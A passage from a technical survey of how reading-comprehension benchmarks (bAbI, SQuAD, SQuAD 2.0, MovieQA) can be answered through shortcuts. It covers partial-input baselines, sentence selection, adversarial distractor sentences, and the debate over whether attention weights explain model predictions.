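Some Who-did-What questions can also be answered from outside knowledge, because the names are real. One question reads "Tottenham manager Juande Ramos has hinted he will allow ____ to leave if the Bulgaria ...", and the candidates are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. Anyone who knows that Berbatov is Bulgarian can answer it without the article. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised such facts. Onishi and colleagues also provide a larger, less filtered training set, and training on it raised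 a question-only model's score from 41.8% to 50.0%. More exposure to the same names could explain the increase, but so could the weaker filtering.

### Stories written by a simulation

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated bAbI with a program that works like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program turns the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football" into three English sentences, with some variation in the verbs. Since it tracks where everything is, it can generate the question "Where is the football?" along with the answer, "playground".

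Each of the 20 tasks is meant to test one skill, such as combining two facts, counting or comparing sizes. Weston and colleagues hoped that success or failure on a task would be unambiguous evidence about that skill. The 20 tasks together use a vocabulary of only about 150 words. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016), a blog post, shows that the first task has only 120 possible statements, built from four people, five ways of saying that someone went somewhere, and six places.

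Kaushik and Lipton ran the key-value memory network on every task. The table shows their results on eight of the tasks, alongside the scores of Weston and colleagues' most developed memory network. That network had the advantage of training on labels that marked which statements supported each answer.

| Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Full input, Weston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
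| 1. One supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% | 100% |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% | 100% |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% | 100% |
| 7. Counting | 94% | 48% | 85% | 85% |
| 13. "They" referring to two people | 94% | 18% | 94% | 100% |
| 16. Induction | 48% | 26% | 47% | 100% |
| 18. Sizes | 93% | 91% | 53% | 95% |
| 20. Motives | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Kaushik and Lipton report that passage-only models exceed 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 tasks, but their table lists 13 above 50% and one at exactly 50%, possibly because of rounding. Chance accuracy also varies by task. A score of 53% is close to chance on task 18, which has yes-or-no questions, but about three times chance on task 1, where the answer is one of six places.

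The way the program generates stories explains most of the high passage-only scores. *Dyna-bAbI* (2021), which rebuilt the simulator, describes each original task as the output of a hard-coded script. Such scripts tend to produce questions about whatever has just happened. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, one story for task 20 ends with Antoine, who is tired, going to the bedroom and taking the pajamas, and the question is why he got the pajamas. Another ends with Jason, who is bored, picking up a football, and the question is why he got the football. A model can predict the question from the last statement, so withholding the question doesn't lower its score. In four of the five sample stories for task 13, the answer is the last place named.

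A model that scores well without the question may still have used much of the passage. Two of the task 2 stories end with Sandra putting down an apple, and the question in both is "Where is the apple?" A model can guess that question, but it still needs a second statement to work out where Sandra was. The 86% on task 2 may come from combining two facts, as Weston and colleagues intended, or from a cruder rule, such as naming the last place mentioned. Withholding the question can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model still sees the whole passage.

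In task 18, a model can mostly do without the passage. In the simulation, chocolate and a box of chocolates have fixed, small sizes, while the sizes of suitcases, chests and other containers vary from story to story. "Is the chocolate bigger than the container?" presumably has the same answer every time, so a model can learn it. That probably explains much of the 91%.

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) cites the task 18 result as an indication that models "abuse shortcuts". Like any partial-input score, the 91% shows only that a shortcut exists, not that a model given the passage uses it. Some models don't learn the shortcut even with the full input. Weston and colleagues' original memory network, trained on 1,000 questions, got only 57% on this task.

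### Three supporting facts and a weak reader

Task 3 has the strangest result in the table: the model scored 60% without the question and 39% with it. A model given the question could learn to ignore it and still score 60%, so training must have failed to find even that solution.

The task is demanding. In one story, Mary picks up a football and carries it to the bathroom and then to the office, where she leaves it, while other people move about and handle other things. The question is "Where was the football before the office?" Stories average 51.9 sentences, according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), and only three of them support the answer.

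Other models can do task 3. Weston and colleagues' original network scored 20% because it could look up only two facts. When they let it look up as many as it needed, it scored 100%. Models can also succeed without having the supporting facts labelled. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) tested two extractive reader models on task 3 with 900 training examples, and BiDAF scored 53% and RaSoR 71%. With 9,000 examples, many models answer bAbI questions perfectly. The comparison between 60% and 39% therefore applies only to one network in one training run and doesn't show that the question is unnecessary.

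The same caution applies to task 16, where Kaushik and Lipton count the passage-only model as matching the full one. The two models score 47% and 48% on a task that a better network solves completely. Kaushik and Lipton list four tasks where the passage-only model matches or beats the full one (3, 13, 16 and 20), but the full model worked well only on 13 and 20. The results on those two tasks are strong evidence that the question adds little.

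### Recommendations and later work

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset or a better model report question-only and passage-only scores. Otherwise a new model may appear better at matching questions with passages when it has only become better at guessing from the passage alone. They also ask researchers to measure how much of the context each model needs, as they tried to do with the last sentence of CBT. The experiments above suggest that researchers should also check first that the model does well on the intact data.

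Kaushik and Lipton are especially wary of cloze datasets, because a program can produce hundreds of thousands of questions without anyone reading them. They also suspect that publishing incentives make the problem worse, since a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out a baseline that makes the dataset look bad.

Nobody appears to have repeated the last-sentence test on CBT with a strong reader, so the claim still rests on the memory network's results. bAbI has been studied further. By 2021, general-purpose pretrained models scored above 99% on the original tasks, so weak readers were no longer a problem, but the stories still had the same regularities. So *Dyna-bAbI* generated new stories that combined the skills in ways the original tasks had not. Even after training on more varied stories, the language model T5 got less than 70% of the more complex combinations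 right, according to the *Dyna bAbI project page*. The near-perfect scores on the original tasks evidently depended a good deal on how narrow those tasks were.

Researchers still use the original version. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) uses it to test a system that combines language models with learned logical rules. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) also uses it, and acknowledges that the small vocabulary may limit how far results generalise.

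## SQuAD: questions answerable from one sentence

Withholding the question or the passage hurt models more on SQuAD than on the other datasets Kaushik and Lipton tested. But a model may still need very little of the passage. A SQuAD passage is a single paragraph, averaging about five sentences. Researchers have tested how much those sentences matter by removing them and by adding new ones.

### Questions written beside the paragraph

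Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most heavily linked on English Wikipedia and kept the paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowdworkers saw one paragraph at a time. They had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it and highlight the shortest piece of text that answered each one. To discourage copying, the researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copy and paste on the website.

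People working this way will tend to write questions about single sentences. They have less than a minute per question, so the easiest method is to pick a fact and reword its sentence as a question. One paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and the question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?"

Rajpurkar and colleagues had already found evidence that most SQuAD questions can be answered from one sentence. Their simple, non-neural classifier scored only 51.0 F1 but chose a span from the right sentence 79.3% of the time. They also labelled 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required several sentences, including those where the only link between sentences was a pronoun such as "they".

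### Fifty questions checked by hand

In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) asked how few sentences a person would need to answer a question. They took 50 random questions from SQuAD's development set and 50 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that other researchers had matched with Wikipedia articles after the questions were written. The TriviaQA documents average 488 sentences per question.

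| Sentences needed | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 28 |
| Two | 3 | 14 |
| Three or more | 1 | 2 |
| Not answerable from the text | 1 | 6 |

Of the 49 answerable SQuAD questions, 45 (92%) needed only one sentence. The exact 95% confidence interval is 80% to 98%, so the share needing more than one could be from 2% to 20%. Rajpurkar and colleagues' estimate of 13.6% falls within that range.

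One of the questions that require two sentences to answer asks what Tesla Electric Light & Manufacturing did. The paragraph names the company in one sentence and describes its work in the next, where it is called only "the company". The unanswerable question asks which famous English Victorian author has papers in a certain library. The paragraph mentions Charles Dickens and Beatrix Potter, but a reader has to already know which of them fits the description.

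On TriviaQA, one sentence was enough for 28 of the 44 answerable questions, or 64% (interval 48% to 78%). The question writers weren't looking at the text, and they often included several details. One question asks which South African civil rights leader is the subject of the 1987 film *Cry Freedom*. The article gives the film's date in its opening sentence and names Steve Biko in a later one. SQuAD's very high share of single-sentence questions therefore seems partly due to how the crowdworkers wrote them. Even so, 42 of the 44 TriviaQA questions needed at most two sentences out of several hundred.

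### The oracle sentence

Min and colleagues then trained and tested two neural reader models on the oracle sentence alone, the one that contains the reference answer. The models were DCN+, which was among the best on SQuAD at the time, and the simpler S-Reader. The table gives their F1 scores, along with results for a sentence selector described below.

| Input | DCN+ on SQuAD | S-Reader on SQuAD | S-Reader on NewsQA |
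|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 83.1 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| Oracle sentence | 85.1 | 84.3 | 75.5 |
| Selector, fixed number of sentences | 79.2 | 78.7 | 62.3 |
| Selector, variable number | 80.6 | 79.8 | 63.2 |

On average, both models did better with one sentence than with the full text. The gain was largest on NewsQA, where the passages average 20 sentences.

The models given only the oracle sentence missed 7% of the SQuAD questions and 14% of the NewsQA questions that the full-text models had answered exactly right. Some of those questions probably required other sentences, though any two separately trained models will disagree on a few questions.

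Picking out the oracle sentence requires knowing the answer. One SQuAD paragraph says that a book promoted "the doctrine of uniformitarianism". The next sentence begins "This theory states that slow geological processes have occurred", and the one after that describes a rival theory, catastrophism. The question asks which theory involves slow geological processes. A person needs the first two sentences to answer it, but the oracle sentence is only the first. Because that sentence names uniformitarianism and leaves out catastrophism, a model can give the right answer without any evidence that uniformitarianism is the theory in question.

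Min and colleagues' error analysis suggests that DCN+ could fairly often answer from the oracle sentence alone even when a question needed more than one sentence. Given only the oracle sentence, DCN+ failed to match the reference answer exactly on 24% of questions. If it had failed on all of the 8% that need more than one sentence, those questions would have made up a third of its failures. Yet in a sample of 50 failures, Min and colleagues classified 29 as correct answers in different words, 20 as mistakes on questions that the sentence did answer, and one as unanswerable even from the full paragraph. They attributed none to a missing second sentence, though their categories may have been too coarse to catch such cases.

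### Choosing sentences without the answer

A fairer test has to choose the sentences from the question alone. Min and colleagues trained a selector to do this, in four steps:

1. For each word in a sentence, the selector computes attention weights over the words of the question and attaches the weighted average of their vectors.
2. A recurrent network processes the sentence in both directions and produces a new vector for each word. It does the same for the question, which the selector then condenses into one vector.
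3. The selector compares each word of the sentence with the question vector, keeps the strongest matches, and turns them into a score for whether the sentence answers the question.
4. It puts the scores for a paragraph on a common scale and passes every sentence above a threshold to the reader model. If none reaches the threshold, it passes on the best one.

The selector started from the weights of a reader model trained on oracle sentences. In the selector's training data, an oracle sentence counted as a wrong choice if the reader scored zero F1 on it.

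The selector's top choice was the oracle sentence for 91.2% of SQuAD questions, compared with 81.2% for TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. On NewsQA the figures were 70.9% and 49.8%. When the selector could choose a variable number of sentences, it chose an average of 1.9 per SQuAD question and included the oracle sentence 99.3% of the time.

With most of the paragraph removed, S-Reader's F1 on SQuAD was almost unchanged (79.8 against 79.9), while DCN+ lost 2.5 points (last two rows of the F1 table). The gain from the oracle sentence disappeared for both models, so most of it probably came from using the answer to choose the sentence. The experiment still shows that a model can answer most SQuAD questions from a small part of the paragraph. Sugawara and colleagues later found a similar result with a much cruder selection rule (see the section on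 ten datasets).

On longer texts, the selector slightly improved F1 without access to the answers. S-Reader's F1 on TriviaQA rose from 59.6 with 69 sentences to 60.5 with about 10. In a version of SQuAD where the system has to search all of Wikipedia, F1 rose from 41.0 with 124 sentences to 42.5 with about 11.

The selector scores each sentence separately, so it is weak on questions that need two sentences. For the geology question, it selected the second and third sentences but left out the first, which shares almost no words with the question, and the reader model answered incorrectly.

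### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the paragraph intact and added a sentence to the end. In their first example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. The reader model BiDAF answered "John Elway" at first, but answered "Jeff Dean" after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

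A program drafted each distractor. It replaced the question's nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and its names and numbers with similar ones. It then picked a fake answer of the right type, such as a person or a date, and used about 50 grammatical rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the English, and others threw out any sentence that was ungrammatical or that contradicted the real answer.

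In AddSent, the harsher version of the test, Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on a model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In AddOneSent, they added one of the sentences at random, and the average fell to 46.6. Human accuracy fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 in AddOneSent. It fell to 79.5 in AddSent, but keeping the worst of several answers also captures people's ordinary mistakes. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched to a wrong answer, they took it from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with only 27.3% of human errors.

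The models clearly used text outside the original answer sentence. They seem to have compared the question with the whole paragraph and answered from the part that most resembled the question. This works well on ordinary SQuAD because a short paragraph seldom contains two sentences that look like the question. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Among the questions that a combination of BiDAF models still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those where it switched to a wrong answer.

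Even ungrammatical text could mislead the models. Jia and Liang searched for the ten-word strings that lowered each of four models' scores the most. The strings they found were gibberish full of words from the question, and they reduced average F1 to 6.7.

Min and colleagues ran their selector on the same test, passing only its top sentence to the reader model. On AddSent, this raised DCN+ from 52.6 to 59.7 F1, but S-Reader only from 57.7 to 58.5. With the oracle sentence, which is never the distractor, both models scored above 82. The selector's modest gains are unsurprising, because it selects the sentence that best fits the question, and Jia and Liang designed their distractors to fit the question closely.

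Training BiDAF on distractors helped little once the distractors changed. When Jia and Liang added computer-generated distractors to its training data, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

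### Answers always in the first sentence

Models can learn to rely on where the answer appears in a paragraph. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained models on only the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the paragraph, about a third of the training set. As a control, it trained models on the same number of questions chosen at random.

BERT scored 85.06 F1 on the normal development set after training on the random sample, but 37.48 after training on the first-sentence sample. With the first-sentence training, it scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else. BiDAF and XLNet showed the same pattern.

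The cause was the position of the answers in the training paragraphs, since shuffling the sentences of those paragraphs brought BERT's score back up to 81.90. Cutting each paragraph down to its first sentence worked nearly as well, at 81.18. That model was trained only on single-sentence SQuAD passages, yet it came within four points of the control on full paragraphs. BERT had learned from longer texts beforehand, but it evidently had little to learn from SQuAD about combining sentences.

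Ko and colleagues' best remedy gives the model the positional cue for free during training, so that it has no reason to learn it. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that the answer starts at word *i*, training uses

*p̂*ᵢ = softmax(log *p*ᵢ + *g b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest, and the model learns the weight *g*. The average value of *g* was 7.42, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by about 1,700. With that much help, the model gains almost nothing by favouring the first sentence itself and has to learn which words answer the question. At test time Ko and colleagues removed the bonus, and BERT scored 81.64.

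This experiment shows what models can learn from lopsided data. It isn't evidence that models trained on the whole of SQuAD had the same bias, and BERT didn't. After normal training it scored 88.68 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.61 on the others. (Language models given very long inputs have position effects of their own, which a later section covers.)

### SQuAD 2.0 and questions without answers

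Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can choose whatever text seems most related to the question without checking that the text is an answer. To discourage this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A system gets credit on these only if it abstains.

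Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions while looking at each paragraph and its original questions. Each new question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Act is a plausible wrong answer.

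The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting answers crowdworkers had in mind, so these answers worked as distractors.

Within a few years, the newest models had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, as Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) report in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. To test whether training on such questions also protected a model against added sentences, they trained three models on each version of SQuAD and attacked them with distractors like Jia and Liang's.

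Distractors lowered the language model RoBERTa's score on answerable questions more after training on SQuAD 2.0 (from 84.8 F1 to 58.0) than after training on the original SQuAD (from 91.5 to 70.5). But the errors were different. The version trained on the original data switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. The SQuAD 2.0 version did so on only 8.0%, and switched to "unanswerable" on another 20.5%. Training on SQuAD 2.0 had helped it reject false answers, but it often did so without returning the correct one. When Tran and colleagues forced it to give an answer, its score under attack rose to 75.1, higher than that of the version trained on the original data.

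Tran and colleagues then designed an attack to exploit the new tendency. They added a near-copy of the question, with a "not" in it, to the paragraph. This addition didn't affect the answer, which was elsewhere in the paragraph. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 78.1 to 21.0, mostly because it labeled the questions unanswerable, and the other two models' scores fell by a similar amount. They suspect that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and predict from that sentence alone whether the question is answerable.

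When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote for SQuAD 2.0, 65 contained a negation, an opposite, a swapped name or number, or some other phrase that clashed with the text. A model can usually detect such a mismatch by comparing the question with one sentence. SQuAD 2.0 made models check that sentence more carefully, but it did little to make them use more of the paragraph.

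### Distractors and recent language models

Jia and Liang's original test is now close to solved, at least for models that train for it. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained ELECTRA-base, a small model by current standards, on a mixture of normal and adversarial examples. With an extra training method that focuses on names, it reached 89.89% exact match on AddSent and 90.73% on normal SQuAD. These figures may overstate its robustness, because a model can learn the patterns of one kind of distractor without becoming robust to others, as BiDAF did.

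Large language models, which get no special training for the test, still make errors when given misleading text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 11 sets of tasks, adding either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. The set closest to SQuAD is MuSiQue, whose questions are meant to need several paragraphs.

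| Model | No distractor | Random document | Look-alike distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on clean input, and adding a random document barely lowered it, but adding a look-alike document lowered it by 50 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13 points with a look-alike, only slightly more than with random text. A high score without distractors is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will do with them.

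These drops aren't directly comparable with those of Jia and Liang, whose crowdworkers rejected any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Lee and colleagues instead describe filtering out distractors that might help a model. If some of the remaining distractors state a false answer outright, the model has to choose between conflicting answers, and a wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean it failed to understand the passage.

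A similar doubt applies to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), in which a model had to retrieve a fact from among 50 distractors. Accuracy was 100% when no distractor closely resembled the evidence sentence, 67% when one did and 33% when two did, apparently with 15 trials for each figure. But the look-alikes differed from the evidence only in a number. If that number was the answer, even a careful reader would have had to guess, and would have scored 50% with one look-alike and 33% with two.

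The effect of a distractor depends on the task and the model as well as on how closely it resembles the evidence. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compares distractors of low and high similarity on three tasks, using fairly small open models. With the more similar distractors, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but rose from 93.8% to 97.8% on the third task, labelled "context".

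## MovieQA: checking attention by deleting sentences

A reader model's attention weights, one for each sentence, can suggest which sentences it uses, but a high weight doesn't guarantee that a sentence affected the answer. In *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018) checked this on their own model by deleting the sentence with the highest weight and recording how often the model could still answer.

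### Questions written from film plots

MovieQA is a set of 14,944 multiple-choice questions about 408 films. Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) created it to test whether a system could understand a film from its video and dialogue. Showing whole films to annotators was too expensive, so they worked from Wikipedia plot summaries, which average 35 sentences.

The annotators saw one paragraph of a summary at a time. They wrote questions with correct answers and marked the smallest set of sentences a person would need to frame and answer each question. Other annotators then wrote four wrong options, using either common sense or misleading facts from the same paragraph. One question is "Where does Sam marry Rosie?", with the options Grey Havens, Gondor, the Shire, Erebor and Mordor. In the summary, the Hobbits "return to the Shire where Sam marries Rosie Cotton". Gondor appears one sentence earlier,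 as the place where Aragorn becomes king.

This procedure resembles SQuAD's, and it also led to questions about single sentences. The marked evidence averages 1.11 sentences per question in the validation set, so at least 89% of those questions have only one evidence sentence. Annotators also tended to reuse the summary's wording. A program that looked for the part of the summary sharing the most distinctive words with the question and an option got 47.6% right, compared with 20% by chance.

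### A model with two levels of attention

Blohm and colleagues gave their model only the plot summaries, without any video. For each answer option, the model works in four steps:

1. It takes each plot sentence separately and uses attention weights to match its words with those of the question and the option.
2. It compares the matched word vectors entry by entry, using their squared differences and their products.
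3. A small network condenses these comparisons into one vector for the sentence.
4. The model repeats the process with whole sentences in place of words, and turns the result into a confidence score for the option.

The model then chooses the option with the highest score. The condensing network had two versions, a convolutional one that looks at short runs of words and a recurrent one that processes the words in order. For each version, an ensemble combined the votes of the best nine of 11 models trained from different random starting points. On the validation set, the convolutional ensemble scored 82.6% and the recurrent one 84.4%. On the test set, the recurrent ensemble scored 85.1%, five points above the previous best system.

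The model handles each sentence separately until step 4, so a sentence's vector contains no information from the sentences around it. This removes one of the usual reasons for distrusting attention.

### How often the evidence ranks first

Blohm and colleagues ranked the sentences by a relevance score to see which mattered most to the model. They took the score from the sentence-level comparison, one step after the attention weights, and averaged the results for the question and the option the model chose. The table shows how often the marked evidence ranked first.

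| Questions | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Answered correctly | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| Answered incorrectly | 35.7% | 34.5% |

A sentence picked at random from a 35-sentence summary would be the evidence about 3% of the time, so these scores are very informative about where the answer is.

The gap between correct and incorrect answers is harder to interpret. The model may go wrong because it attends to the wrong sentence. But the relevance score depends partly on the option the model chose, so the wrong choice could instead cause the misplaced attention. If the model favours Gondor for some other reason, the sentence about Gondor will match that option and rank highly.

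### Deleting the most attended sentence

When Blohm and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentence from each summary, the convolutional ensemble's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 32.1% and the recurrent ensemble's from 84.4% to 32.2%. Both kept 19% of their above-chance performance. Blohm and colleagues did not retrain the models on the shortened summaries, but a summary missing one sentence in 35 is still fairly normal, so unfamiliar input probably explains little of the drop.

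Even 19% may overstate how much the models got from the remaining sentences, because some questions can be answered without the plot. Tapaswi and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 25.3%. People given no story answered 27.6% of 200 questions correctly, or 24.7% excluding questions that gave away the film, for instance by naming Darth Vader. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on MovieQA without any plots. It scored 34.2% from the options alone and 37.3% with the question as well, more than the ensembles scored with 34 sentences of plot left.

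The comparison is loose, since RoBERTa is a stronger model and had trained specifically to answer without the plot. But the ensembles' remaining 32% could come largely from cues in the options. (An even higher figure, about 50%, comes from Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?* Their model saw only questions and options, but its word vectors came from the plot summaries of the same films. With vectors from general news text, it scored 20.3%.)

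For comparison, one author in the attention study tried 20 random questions with the sentence containing the answer removed from each summary. The author got 11 right (55%), nine by working out the answer from the rest of the plot and two by guessing. With so few questions, the exact 95% confidence interval is 32% to 77%. The models' test was also slightly different, because it removed the sentence that the model ranked first. The author is also not a typical reader.

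The nine deduced answers still suggest that the sentence containing the answer is often unnecessary, because the rest of the summary also supports the answer, as the second whale-oil sentence did in the lighthouse passage. The models' losses therefore probably come partly from a failure to use the remaining text and partly from the missing information.

### Replacing words and adding a sentence

In a less drastic test, Blohm and colleagues kept the top-ranked sentence but replaced its most attended words with random ones. Replacing a single word lowered accuracy considerably, and replacing ten or more lowered it to about 30%, much the same as deleting the sentence. This is unsurprising, since plot sentences average 20 words. On 20 questions, a human annotator coped better than the models with up to five replacements, but with more, the annotator's accuracy fell just as sharply.

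The models were much less sensitive to harmless changes of wording. Replacing common words with synonyms changed a quarter of the questions but lowered each ensemble's score by less than one point. The models evidently didn't depend on exact word matches, probably because their pretrained word vectors place synonyms close together.

In another test, the researchers left the summary intact and added a string of ten words to the end, following Jia and Liang's method for SQuAD. Random strings had almost no effect. The researchers then changed the string one word at a time to lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on 200 questions after two rounds of these changes.

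| Words available for the added string | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| No string added | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Common English words | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Common words and words from the question | 57.4% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus words from the wrong options | 13.6% | 23.2% |

One meaningless string brought the convolutional models' accuracy below chance, even though the evidence sentence was still in the text. Strings designed for one version worked about as well on the other. So although the models usually needed one particular sentence to answer correctly, the rest of the text also affected their answers, and a string that matched a wrong option closely enough could outweigh the evidence.

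### How much the deletion test establishes

Attention and deletion agree here, and the numbers fit together quite well. The percentages in the attention table imply that a single convolutional model answered about 79% of questions correctly. For 64% of all questions, it was right and ranked the evidence first. For the other 15%, it was right but ranked another sentence first. Suppose that deleting the top sentence reduced the model to guessing on the 64% and made no difference to the 15%. Its accuracy would then be

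15% + 0.2 × 64% = 28%

The actual average was 31.6%, roughly what one would expect if the models usually answered from the evidence sentence whenever they ranked it first. Other explanations could produce a similar figure.

Blohm and colleagues say the drop proves the model focuses on the correct sentence. That claim is too strong, partly because they didn't delete a random sentence as a control. That control probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion much, since a random deletion would rarely remove the evidence. A later section covers control deletions of the same length as the evidence.

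A harder test would have been to delete the sentence that shares the most words with the question and the correct option. On MovieQA this will often be the sentence the model ranks first. If deleting it caused a similar drop in accuracy, the experiment would be weaker evidence about attention, because simple word matching would find the important sentence equally well.

For the word-replacement attack, the researchers chose the sentence that ranked first for the correct answer, and they seem to have done the same for the deletion test. That choice relies on the answer key, like the choice of the oracle sentence in the SQuAD experiments. Deleting the sentence removes the best support for the correct option and leaves whatever supports the other four.

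The most serious limitation is that the evidence for nearly every question is in one sentence. If a question needs two sentences, deleting either will make the model do worse, and a high rank for one doesn't show whether the model used the other. Even on MovieQA, a single marked sentence may not be enough. A human evaluator correctly answered 50 questions that the convolutional models had all got wrong, and judged that 36% of them required working out what a pronoun or similar expression referred to. One question asks what happens to humans found in Narnia. The evidence sentence says "they are to be brought to her", and a reader has to learn elsewhere that "her" means the White Witch.

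### The dispute over attention as explanation

Three 2019 papers tested attention more generally, mostly on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Their results were less favourable to attention than those on MovieQA, although their conclusions conflict.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure they used was leave-one-out, which removes a word and records how much the model's output changes. The other was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's representation.

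They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings. It is the share of word pairs in a text that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The table gives average values for a recurrent network and for a simpler network whose word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words.

| Dataset | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Simpler network, gradient |
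|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

A τ of 0.20 means that attention and the gradient put 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The much higher values for the simpler network suggest that most of the disagreement comes from mixing information between words before the attention step. But the simpler network was also markedly worse at answering questions.

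Jain and Wallace acknowledge that low values of τ could partly reflect noise, since most words in a long article have little effect on the answer and their ranking hardly matters. But they point out that leave-one-out and the gradient generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

They then changed only the network's attention weights. For one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. They also searched for very different weights that gave almost the same output, and found them for many other examples. They concluded that showing which words received attention could not establish why the model made its prediction.

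Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an experiment closer to the MovieQA deletion. They classified documents by topic or review rating with a network that assigns attention weights to sentences. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

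Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted category. This is partly because several sentences in a review may reveal how much the writer liked the product. In MovieQA, usually only one sentence states the answer, which is probably much of the reason deleting one sentence was so damaging.

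Serrano and Smith also removed weights one at a time until the category changed. In every model whose word vectors included information from neighbouring words, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without such information, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the simpler network.

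Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its weights with parameters that it learned along with the rest of the network. Weights that someone finds separately for each example may not correspond to anything a trained model would produce. They proposed four tests:

- They fixed all the weights at the same value. On one set of news articles, this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model didn't need attention for that task, so changing its weights couldn't reveal much about attention as an explanation.
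- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. On one medical dataset it varied a good deal, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.
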